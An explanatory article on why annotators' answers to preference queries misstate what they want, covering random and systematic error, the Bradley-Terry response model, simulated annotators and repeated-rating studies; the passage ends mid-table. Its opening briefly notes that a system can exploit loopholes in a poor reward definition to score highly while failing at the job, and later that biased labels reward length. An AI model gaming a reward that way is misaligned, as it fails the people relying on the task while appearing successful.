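# Why people's answers to preference questions misstate what they want, and what this does to reward learning

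## What makes an answer to a preference query wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards an objective that nobody has written as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to get high numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers often cannot supply a good reward function because success is hard to define and measure in many tasks, and a system can exploit loopholes in a poor definition to score highly while failing at the job. RLHF uses human judgements instead of a formula. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, and has since become a central step in training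 chatbots.

Human judgements are often collected through preference queries, which show a person two options and ask which is better. The person who answers, called the annotator, may be a paid labeller, a study participant or an ordinary user. Reward learning from these answers assumes that annotators pick the option that better serves their objective. Sometimes they pick the other one, and the recorded answer doesn't show the mistake.

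### From one question to a trained chatbot

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies. In one query, the two replies answer a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One reply works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. The annotator reads both, picks one or declares a tie, and marks whether the preferred reply is slightly or significantly better.

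Suppose the annotator picks the long reply. The dataset then gains an entry with the question, the two replies and a label marking the long one as the choice. The entry doesn't include the reason for the choice. The annotator may have found the list useful, or may have skimmed both replies and taken the longer one's length as a sign of effort.

The next step is reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from such labels. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to take a question and a reply and output a number, the learned reward. Training adjusts the program until the replies that annotators picked tend to get higher numbers. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of picking one reply over another rises with the gap between their rewards. Finally, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot's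 policy, its rule for choosing what to say, towards replies that score well. No annotator needs to see these new replies. If the labels favoured longer replies, the chatbot is now rewarded for length in answers about tax and medicine too.

### Random and systematic error

The true reward function scores options by how well they serve the annotator's own objective. An answer is a misstatement when it departs from that function, for instance by picking the option with the lower true reward. Whether other people would give the same answer doesn't matter. Someone who wants short replies but picks a long one because it looked thorough has misstated a preference, even if everyone else agrees with the choice.

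The damage misstatements do depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose the short necklace reply is worth 5 points to an annotator and the long one 4. If the annotator picks the wrong reply at random one time in five, a learner that follows the majority of five independent answers gets the order wrong about 6% of the time, and with 25 answers about 0.04% of the time. Now suppose instead that the annotator overrates the long reply by two points because of its length, so that it seems worth 6, and picks it seven times in ten. The majority is then wrong 84% of the time with five answers and 98% of the time with 25.

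The slips in the first case are random error, which varies each time the question is asked and favours neither option because of its features. The bias towards longer replies is systematic error, which pushes answers in a predictable direction, so more data only strengthens the wrong conclusion. People building a dataset don't ask one person the same question 25 times, but the bias is repeated across thousands of different pairs in which one reply is longer than the other.

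### Where an answer can go astray

An annotator may have no settled preference between the two options even before the question is asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two widely used datasets of human preference scores, and found that typical annotators, not just a few unreliable ones, routinely treated similar prompts inconsistently. An answer given without a settled preference is hard to call a misstatement, because there is no true reward to misstate, but the label still enters the dataset as if there were one.

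An annotator with a firm preference can still interpret the question differently from how it was meant. Zhang and colleagues studied collections that include the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply introduces itself in character as a server, and the other imitates the server's command line. "Which is better?" could mean which is more useful, which follows the instruction more literally, or which most users would like. An annotator may answer any of these questions sincerely and still misreport what they would want from the system.

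Annotators can also lack the information they need to choose correctly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how to build a large preference dataset, notes that human annotators may not be experts in all the mathematics and coding problems they see. Another prompt in the collections asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one reply offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead. An annotator who wants correct mathematics but does not know the subject could easily choose that reply.

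In other cases the annotator could have judged the substance but relied on a cue or a shortcut instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two examples among its common sources of error in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

Finally, a person may answer to steer the system. A user who is tired of long replies might choose the shorter of two, even though the longer one was more useful, hoping that the chatbot will learn to be brief. The choice may be sensible as a message to the system, but a learner that treats it as a judgment of these two replies will draw the wrong conclusion about which was more useful.

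### Three yardsticks

No instrument reads off a person's true reward, so researchers who want to call an answer wrong need a substitute.

Some studies give participants an objective, such as points for reaching a goal and deductions for collisions, and count how often they choose the option with fewer points. The correct answer is then known exactly, but the objective is the experimenter's. Participants may misremember the rules or not care much about points, and they may pursue an assigned objective in a small game differently from their own. Objectives given in words also leave things unspecified. In *Preference Transformer*, a study of teaching simulated robots from preferences, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) told annotators that a hopping robot should travel as far as possible while using as little energy as possible. They didn't specify how much extra distance would justify using more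 energy, so two annotators could both follow the instruction and choose differently.

A second substitute is the same person's answer on another occasion. Because it needs no outside authority, it is the closest of the three to the definition of a misstatement. If someone reverses a choice and nothing else has changed, at least one of the two answers was wrong, or there was no preference to report. But the comparison doesn't show which answer to discard, and people do sometimes change their minds. It also misses systematic error, since an annotator who is always swayed by length will still answer consistently. When researchers use similar prompts instead of identical ones, some of the inconsistency may be a reasonable response to the difference.

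Researchers can also judge answers against an outside standard, such as an expert's verdict, a verified solution or a score computed by a simulation. This works well where the annotator plainly wants what the standard measures, such as the correct answer to a sum, but less well elsewhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several labelling methods with a human-verified "gold" set, which it divided into objective preferences and subjective, potentially controversial ones. Language models that were guided by humans and could retrieve similar examples matched the original gold labels better than purely human annotation did. That is a sign of quality for the objective preferences, but for the subjective ones it may mean only that the method reproduces the taste of whoever made the gold labels.

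### A hard case: the robot-hand labels

Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the standard it is checked against. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared human labels for a simulated robot hand with the simulation's own reward function. The hand, called Adroit, has to turn a pen until it matches a target orientation. The labels came from two datasets, each with 100 labelled pairs of short clips. According to *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the recordings behind "pen-human" are 25 demonstrations by human experts, while those behind "pen-cloned" are half such demonstrations and half the output of a program that imitates them. The labels contradicted the reward function for 60% of the pairs in pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned, and Yang and colleagues called the annotations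 "exceptionally noisy".

Noise alone does not easily explain the labels. An annotator who tossed a coin would contradict the reward about half the time, and one who followed the reward with occasional slips would contradict it less often. With 100 pairs, a coin produces 60 or more contradictions in about 3% of cases and 55 or more in about 18%. The labels may therefore be unrelated to the reward, or contradict it slightly more often than chance, but they do not look like the work of people who tried to follow it and mostly succeeded. Carelessness is not an obvious cause either. The labels come from the repository of Kim and colleagues, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes the labellers as domain experts who worked from specific criteria.

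Part of the figure could come from how the answers were counted. Kim and colleagues let annotators give a neutral answer when they could not decide, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how their percentages treat these ties. If 20 of 100 answers were ties counted as contradictions, 40 contradictions among the other 80 would bring the total to 60%, and random guessing would produce 40 contradictions in 80 answers on average. The pairs may also have been very hard to compare. When every clip in a dataset shows an expert, the differences between clips can be too small to see.

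Another possibility is that the annotators judged by a different standard. Farama's *Adroit Pen*, the documentation for the current version of the simulation, describes the detailed reward as the sum of a small penalty for distance from the target, a term of at most 1 per time step for matching orientation, a penalty of 5 for dropping the pen, and bonuses of 10 and 50 for coming within two tolerances of the target. One step inside the tighter tolerance therefore adds as much reward as the maximum orientation term does over 50 steps. Someone watching a three-second clip might reasonably care more about steady, controlled movement than about briefly reaching the right angle.

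Kim and colleagues had already found high rates of disagreement between people and simulated rewards on other robot tasks, but they drew the opposite lesson. In one of their examples, the built-in reward ranks a four-legged robot higher because it is nearer the goal, although it has flipped onto its back. The human annotator prefers the robot that is still upright, correctly considering something the formula does not account for. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also warns against treating human preferences and reward-based ones as interchangeable.

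Yang and colleagues also corrupted labels on purpose in a different task, with a four-legged robot, and every preference-based method they tested got worse as the share of corrupted labels approached 50%. This supports their claim that the pen labels limit what a system can learn about the simulation's reward, but it does not show that the annotators misreported their own judgement. Results with the pen labels also depended heavily on the learning method. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, while LiRE, an earlier method, scored only 4.5 and 14.4. They attribute LiRE's low scores to its reliance on repeated clips. Their own high scores are not evidence that the labels are good, because those scores may be due mostly to the expert demonstrations in the data.

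On balance, the 60% and 55% figures measure how far apart two standards are, and there isn't enough evidence to treat them as rates of human error. The annotators' criteria for the pen task would help settle this, as would a second round of answers from the same people. Kim and colleagues print their criteria for four other kinds of task, but not for the pen task.

### Error and disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether one annotator must be mistaken when two label the same pair differently. They used MultiPref, where four annotators judge each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators score each reply from 1 to 5. Leaving aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted the apparent causes into ten kinds,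 in four classes. One disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
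| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row, named "Genuine Errors" in a workshop abstract of *Diverging Preferences*, concerns error, and the errors are in the chatbot's replies. An annotator who preferred a reply containing a false statement may have missed it, which would be a misstatement if they wanted accuracy, or may have seen it and thought it minor, which would not. The other rows may also include misstatements. Two people can disagree about verbosity because they want different amounts of detail, or because one of them mistook length for quality. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts, and their agreement with one another was moderate (a Cohen's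 kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The taxonomy is good evidence that much disagreement has a sensible explanation, but it cannot give the share of answers that misstate what the annotator wanted. It also leaves out the pairs on which everyone agreed, so it would not reveal a bias they all shared.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, also lists errors with demographics and preferences as annotator factors, and separates systematic from random variation. Reward learning often blurs these distinctions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an idealised set-up in which each pair has a probability that represents the whole population's preference, and one annotator's label is a random draw from it. Suppose that 70% of people firmly want the short necklace reply and 30% firmly want the long one. The pooled labels then look exactly like those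 of one person who wants the short reply and slips three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave the winning reply about as large a lead on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A learner can tell firm differences of taste from random slips only if the data show who gave each label and include some people's repeat answers to the same question.

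## How do reward learners allow for wrong answers?

If an annotator prefers the short necklace reply on Monday and the long one on Tuesday, no reward function can rank each above the other. A learner that treated every answer as correct would fail at the first such contradiction. Reward learners avoid this with a response model, a rule that gives the chance of each answer for any true reward. They then search for the reward function that makes the observed answers most likely. The usual rule goes back to psychological research of the 1920s on how people compare weights, shades of grey and handwriting.

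### Perception with noise

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two things repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He concluded that a person's impression of the quality of a handwriting sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that each comparison reports which sample makes the better impression at that moment. A careful person can therefore misrank two samples if the poorer one happens to make an unusually good impression.

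An option with reward r has a perceived value of r + ε, where ε is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. He spaced his scale of quality so that impressions would be normally distributed, and did not claim this as a discovery.

The error rate then gives the distance between two options. If both impressions have standard deviation σ and vary independently, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, or about 1.41σ. Someone who chooses sample A over sample B 76% of the time must, on average, see A as one σ better than B.

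Reward learning usually replaces the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts Thompson and Singh's 1967 psychological arguments for each choice. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal. If it is the strongest of them, its distribution approaches the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. Gumbel noise is also more practical because it leads to a much simpler formula.

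### From Gumbel noise to the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), and that each perceived value U includes its own independent Gumbel noise, which falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). The rationality parameter β is large when the noise is small. The derivation is easiest with the quantity T = e^(−βU), which is small when the perceived value is high. For option A,

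P(T(A) > t) = e^(−at), where a = e^(βr(A)).

The same holds for B, with b = e^(βr(B)). T(A) and T(B) therefore behave like the waiting times of two alarm clocks that ring at random, at average rates a and b, and the annotator picks A if A's clock rings first. A's clock rings at time t with density a·e^(−at), and B's clock is still silent at that moment with probability e^(−bt). Adding up over all possible times gives

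P(A preferred to B) = ∫ a·e^(−at)·e^(−bt) dt = a/(a + b), with t running from 0 to ∞.

Dividing the top and bottom by a, and writing a and b in terms of the rewards, gives the standard response model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to choose either option. As the gap grows, the chance of choosing the option with the higher reward rises towards 1. With β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

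Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 4 to an annotator, and β = 1. The annotator then picks the middle outcome over the worst with probability 0.73, the best over the middle with probability 0.95, and the best over the worst with probability 0.98.

Researchers have arrived at the fraction a/(a + b) several times, not always to model noise. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where judging only a few samples at a time is easier and less tiring for the senses. He and Terry gave each item a positive number for its "worth" and postulated that the worths set the relative chances of selection.

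Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a customer picks tea twice as often as coffee from a long menu, the ratio must still be two to one when the menu lists only tea and coffee. Hamilton and colleagues show that choices obey this axiom only if every option has a number such that its chance of being chosen is that number divided by the total for all the options on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

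According to Bradley, models with normal and Gumbel noise give very similar results, so the choice between them matters little in practice. He also describes a way to check whether the model fits the data. In a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, the fitted model predicted that the first version would beat the second about 24 times in 140. It won 28 times, and a test on the whole table of results gave no reason to doubt the model. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his data from food and consumer testing. In a chatbot dataset, most pairs of replies appear only once or a few times, so there is no such table of repeated comparisons to check.

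### Fitting a reward to the answers

The learner now needs a way to score a candidate reward function against the answers. The standard score is the cross-entropy loss:

loss(r̂) = −Σ log P(chosen option preferred to the other, given r̂).

Here r̂ is the learned reward, and the sum runs over all the answers. The reward function with the lowest loss is the one that makes the observed answers most likely, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

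If a learner already has the right rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for three outcomes, an annotator who picks the middle outcome over the worst adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks the worst adds 1.31. When the annotator compares the best outcome with the worst, a correct answer adds only 0.02 and a mistaken one adds 4.02. Mistakes on pairs that look easy therefore add a lot to the total loss. If 73 of 100 answers favour the middle outcome over the worst, the loss is lowest when the learned gap between them is log(73/27), or about 1, where the predicted share of answers matches the observed share.

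Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this loss in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and a clip's reward was the sum of the rewards at each moment. Annotators could also declare a tie, which counted as half an answer for each clip, or say that the clips were impossible to compare, which excluded the pair.

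In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone who uses this loss for chatbots reduces graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", to a chosen and a rejected reply before training. This discards the annotator's report of how large the difference was, so the learner has to infer it from the pattern of choices.

That pattern is only informative if the annotator sometimes chooses the worse option. If one option wins every time, the loss keeps falling as its learned reward rises, and no finite value is best. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that rules this out: however one splits the options into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Reward models for chatbots don't rate a fixed list of options, but they face a similar problem and need something to limit the size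 of their rewards. Christiano and colleagues, for example, added a penalty on large weights in the network.

### Why errors are informative

An annotator who never made mistakes would give the same answers whether the three outcomes were worth 0, 1 and 4 or 0, 1 and 2, so a reward learner could not distinguish the two cases with any amount of data. With β = 1, the learner can distinguish them because the error rates depend on the rewards. The best outcome loses to the middle one about 5% of the time when the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and 27% of the time when they are 0, 1 and 2.

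The size of the gap matters whenever a system has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose it can have the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. If the rewards for the worst, middle and best outcomes are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble is worth 1.6 on average, so the system should take it. If the best outcome's reward is only 2, the gamble is worth 0.8, and the system should take the certain outcome.

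Knox and colleagues use a similar case to prove that error-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined. A safe action is worth 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, an annotator who compares the outcomes without error prefers the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the answers are identical.

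Noise solves this problem in principle, but it barely helps when the gaps are this large. With β = 1, an annotator would wrongly choose safety over the prize about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. No realistic dataset could distinguish these rates. The learner can estimate a gap from errors when the gap is not much larger than the noise, because people then make errors often enough to count.

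Annotators can also compare gambles, which reveals the size of reward differences even when annotators make no errors. Knox and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work by Skalse and others did this by having each question compare two probability distributions over outcomes. With ordinary preference queries, however, the learner has to infer the size of a reward difference from the error rate. It will therefore attribute anything else that makes an annotator more or less consistent to a difference in reward.

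### Why β and the scale of reward cannot be separated

In the response model, β and the rewards appear only as a product, so rewards of 0, 1 and 4 with β = 1 give the same answer probabilities as rewards of 0, 10 and 40 with β = 0.1. A reward learner therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether the annotator cares a little about the outcomes and judges them carefully, or cares a great deal and judges them carelessly.

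The usual solution is to fix one of the two numbers by convention. Thurstone used the noise in one of his samples as the unit of measurement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets the noise scale to 1, so β = 1. A learned gap of 1 then means that the annotator picks the better option 73% of the time, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters to the annotator.

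For many purposes the scale of the learned reward doesn't matter, because multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best. It matters once another term is added to the reward, such as a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to its starting point. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, train policies for many simulated users with such a penalty. They first rescale each user's learned reward to the same spread, so that one penalty strength works for all of them. This makes the training comparable across users but doesn't show which users cared more about the result.

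The zero point of the reward scale is also arbitrary, since adding the same amount to both options leaves the difference between them unchanged. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason. But a shift can change the best policy when the system's actions affect when a task ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step towards a goal has a reward of -1. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but each step then has a reward of +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

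### Errors that don't fade as the gap grows

Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare when one option is much better than the other. A gap of 10 with β = 1 leaves about one mistake in 22,000 answers. Real annotators press the wrong key or look away more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that an annotator responds at random 10% of the time, whatever the two clips show:

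P(A preferred to B) = 0.9/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) + 0.05.

Assuming that 10% of answers are random sets the minimum error rate at 5%, because a random answer is right half the time. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option falls from 0.73 to 0.71 for 1 over 0, from 0.95 to 0.91 for 4 over 1, and from 0.98 to 0.93 for 4 over 0.

The change matters most when an annotator makes a mistake on an obvious pair. At a learned gap of 10, a wrong answer adds about 10 to the ordinary loss, and the learner may distort other rewards to reduce that loss. With the constant error rate, the same answer adds about 3, and widening the gap further adds almost nothing. The 10% figure was an assumption applied equally to every annotator and every pair of clips.

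### Simulated annotators

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests how well reward learners cope with errors by using programs to answer preference queries about simulated robots. Each program uses the task's true reward function but departs from it in one specific way. The departures come from a version of the Bradley-Terry model with two extra parameters: γ, which reduces the weight of earlier moments in a clip, and ε, the chance of giving the opposite answer by accident.

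| Simulated annotator | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | β → ∞ |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley-Terry model | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but reverses some answers at random | ε = 0.1 |
| Myopic | Answers like Oracle, but gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward | minimum reward above 0 |
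| Equal | Declares a tie when the total rewards are close | tie margin above 0 |

Stoc and Mistake produce random errors, while Myopic produces a systematic one. With γ = 0.9, Myopic gives a reward ten steps before the end of the clip only 35% of the weight of a reward at the end, and repeating the question produces the same wrong answer. Skip and Equal decline to choose when a forced choice would provide little information, which is not an error.

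Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, answers from Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle's. Stoc's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the learners also used, so the learners' assumption about those errors was correct. But a correct response model doesn't make up for the information lost to noisy answers when the number of queries is limited. *B-Pref* offers less evidence about annotators whose errors follow an unknown rule, and Lee and colleagues accept that perhaps none of their programs matches real behaviour exactly.

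These simulations have become a standard test. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a learning method meant to withstand noisy preferences, reuses the B-Pref annotators. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) instead adjusts β until about 95% of simulated answers agree with the reward. That percentage depends on the pairs being compared as well as the annotator. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 4, and each pair is compared equally often, β has to be about 1.8 to reach 95%, and nearly all the errors come from comparing 0 with 1. If every pair were that close, the same annotator would be right only 86% of the time.

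Kim and Choi still used B-Pref noise in August 2026 to test a method that first trains policies for easily satisfied users, then builds on them for the others. Their users are scripts with preferences about, for instance, how fast a simulated robot should run. With 12 such users, noise reduced the average satisfaction achieved by ordinary reward learning from 0.34 to 0.31 on one running task but raised it from 0.25 to 0.31 on a hopping task. The averages come from only three training runs, so the rise is weak evidence that noise helped, but such errors were evidently not the main obstacle in these tasks.

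### What the model assumes

In the Bradley-Terry model, each option has one true reward, which stays fixed while the annotator answers. Lambert argues that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed and can be circular when the choice is complex. No reward function can represent circular preferences. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the first of three replies beats the second two times in three, the second beats the third just as often, and the third beats the first just as often. The best a learner can do is give all three the same reward and predict 50% for every pair. This circular pattern comes from combining several people's answers, but one person's inconsistent choices would have the same effect. Even a person with a fixed reward may not judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people look at how far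 the behaviour falls short of the best available.

Reward learners also assume that errors are independent. Thurstone saw two reasons why a reader's impressions of two handwriting samples might be correlated. A reader in a generous mood rates both more highly, while a very good sample can make the one beside it look worse. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the noise in their difference shrinks from 1.41σ to σ, so the annotator makes fewer mistakes and the learner's estimate of the gap between the samples grows. The loss also treats separate answers as independent. But a tired annotator makes many related errors, and a thousand such answers contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

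The model also assumes that the error rate depends only on the reward gap. Thurstone gave a counterexample in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another paper from 1927. He imagined three handwriting samples, A, B and C, in rising order of quality, with impressions that vary more for the better samples. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but a reader would pick the better sample 71% of the time in both cases. A learner with a single β would estimate the gaps to be equal. Bradley noticed that when the Bradley-Terry model failed to fit real tests, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Such a characteristic can change the learned reward as well as make it less precise.

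Most learners also apply the same β to everyone. A careful annotator and a hurried one may share an objective but make mistakes at different rates, and a learner that pools their answers will infer a gap that fits neither. Pooling can also make differences in taste look like carelessness, as in the necklace example. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the pork from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, while the second chose it in 7 of 10. In the pooled answers, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is close to what coin tosses would produce. A separate test for disagreement gave a result that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the judges had the same preferences.

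## Do people hold a settled preference before they are asked?

The Bradley-Terry model treats each answer as a noisy report of a reward the annotator already has. But since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have gathered evidence that people also answer questions on which they have no settled opinion.

### Answers without opinions

In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this work to AI training. They explain that some respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Non-attitudes don't predict people's behavior or fit with their answers on related issues, and the spread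 of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Unstable answers alone don't prove that someone has no opinion. If each answer is a fixed attitude plus independent noise, the correlation between two askings is

variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of noise).

When the noise in people's answers has twice the variance of their attitudes, the correlation between their answers on two occasions is only one third, even though everyone has an attitude. Researchers can distinguish this from a case where people have no attitude by asking several questions about the same issue each time and averaging the answers. With four questions, the correlation between the averages in this example rises to two thirds. If people have no attitude, it stays near zero.

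Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to have stable preferences when one chatbot reply is clearly better than another. They worry more about non-attitudes in value-laden or unfamiliar judgements, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or gives good emotional support.

### Preferences built on the spot

A person can also have relevant values without having ranked the options in advance. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people in this position construct a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The preference may be real when they state it, but a different way of asking can bring other considerations to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

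Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic described a related pattern in 1971, which the economists Grether and Plott studied in 1979. People may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a safe bet offers a 90% chance of $10, and a long shot offers a 10% chance of $90. Both pay $9 on average. Someone might choose the safe bet but value it at $8 and the long shot at $12, perhaps because people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they name a price.

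A learner trained only on this person's choices will rank the safe bet higher, and one trained only on the prices will rank the long shot higher. No single reward function fits both. The person treats the long shot as equal to $12 and the safe bet as equal to $8, and presumably prefers $12 to $8, so they should choose the long shot, but they choose the safe bet. Chatbot datasets raise the same problem, because annotators choose between replies in some and score each reply in others.

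### Choices that go round in a circle

Preferences are intransitive when someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. No reward function r can agree with all three choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

A sensible rule of thumb can produce such a circle. Suppose an annotator compares three replies. Reply A scores 9 for accuracy and has 300 words, B scores 8 and has 200 words, and C scores 7 and has 100 words. The annotator ignores one-point differences in accuracy and picks the shorter reply, but picks the more accurate one when the difference is larger. The annotator therefore picks B over A and C over B, but A over C.

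If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, the learned rewards are equal, as in the example from Dong and colleagues. If it contains only A against B and B against C, C gets the highest reward and A the lowest, even though the annotator would choose A over C if asked. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the researchers happened to include.

Someone's combined answers can form a circle even if they never held circular preferences. This matters for the debate over Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choice, to which Regenwetter and colleagues later replied. If a person's ranking changes from day to day but is always consistent, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true on any given day. Over many days, the percentages of the time that each statement is true can add up to no more than 200%. In the example from Dong and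 colleagues, each statement held two times in three, which adds up to exactly 200%, so one person with changing rankings could produce it. Someone who made each choice 90% of the time would reach 270%, which no mixture of consistent rankings can explain.

### Repeated ratings in chatbot data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PRISM and PluriHarms, because preference datasets rarely record the same person judging the same item twice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 user prompts from 0 (completely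 benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. They found a median inconsistency rate per annotator of 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, which is why they call inconsistency routine.

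The PRISM figures are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the participant rated two replies that differed at least slightly, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a real difference between the replies.

The gap between 19.9% and 56.4% also suggests that the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM instead of 683. Of these, 54.9% are inconsistent, which is close to the median. Their average score difference of 23.7 points doesn't fit the smaller set well either. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 60 on average, but the strictest repeats differed by only 35.

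The larger set may contain many pairs of different replies to one prompt. Four replies make six pairs, so 8,011 opening messages could produce about 48,000 pairs. A person with clear preferences should give good and bad replies different scores. Unless the larger set excludes such pairs, neither its 54.9% nor its median can be used as a measure of inconsistency.

### Forty-four repeated items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They sorted these cases based on the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether several standards conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference.

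| Classification | Cases | Basis | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | No plausible preference to report | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Reasonable standards point in different directions | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A score that suggests confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeats the user's message |
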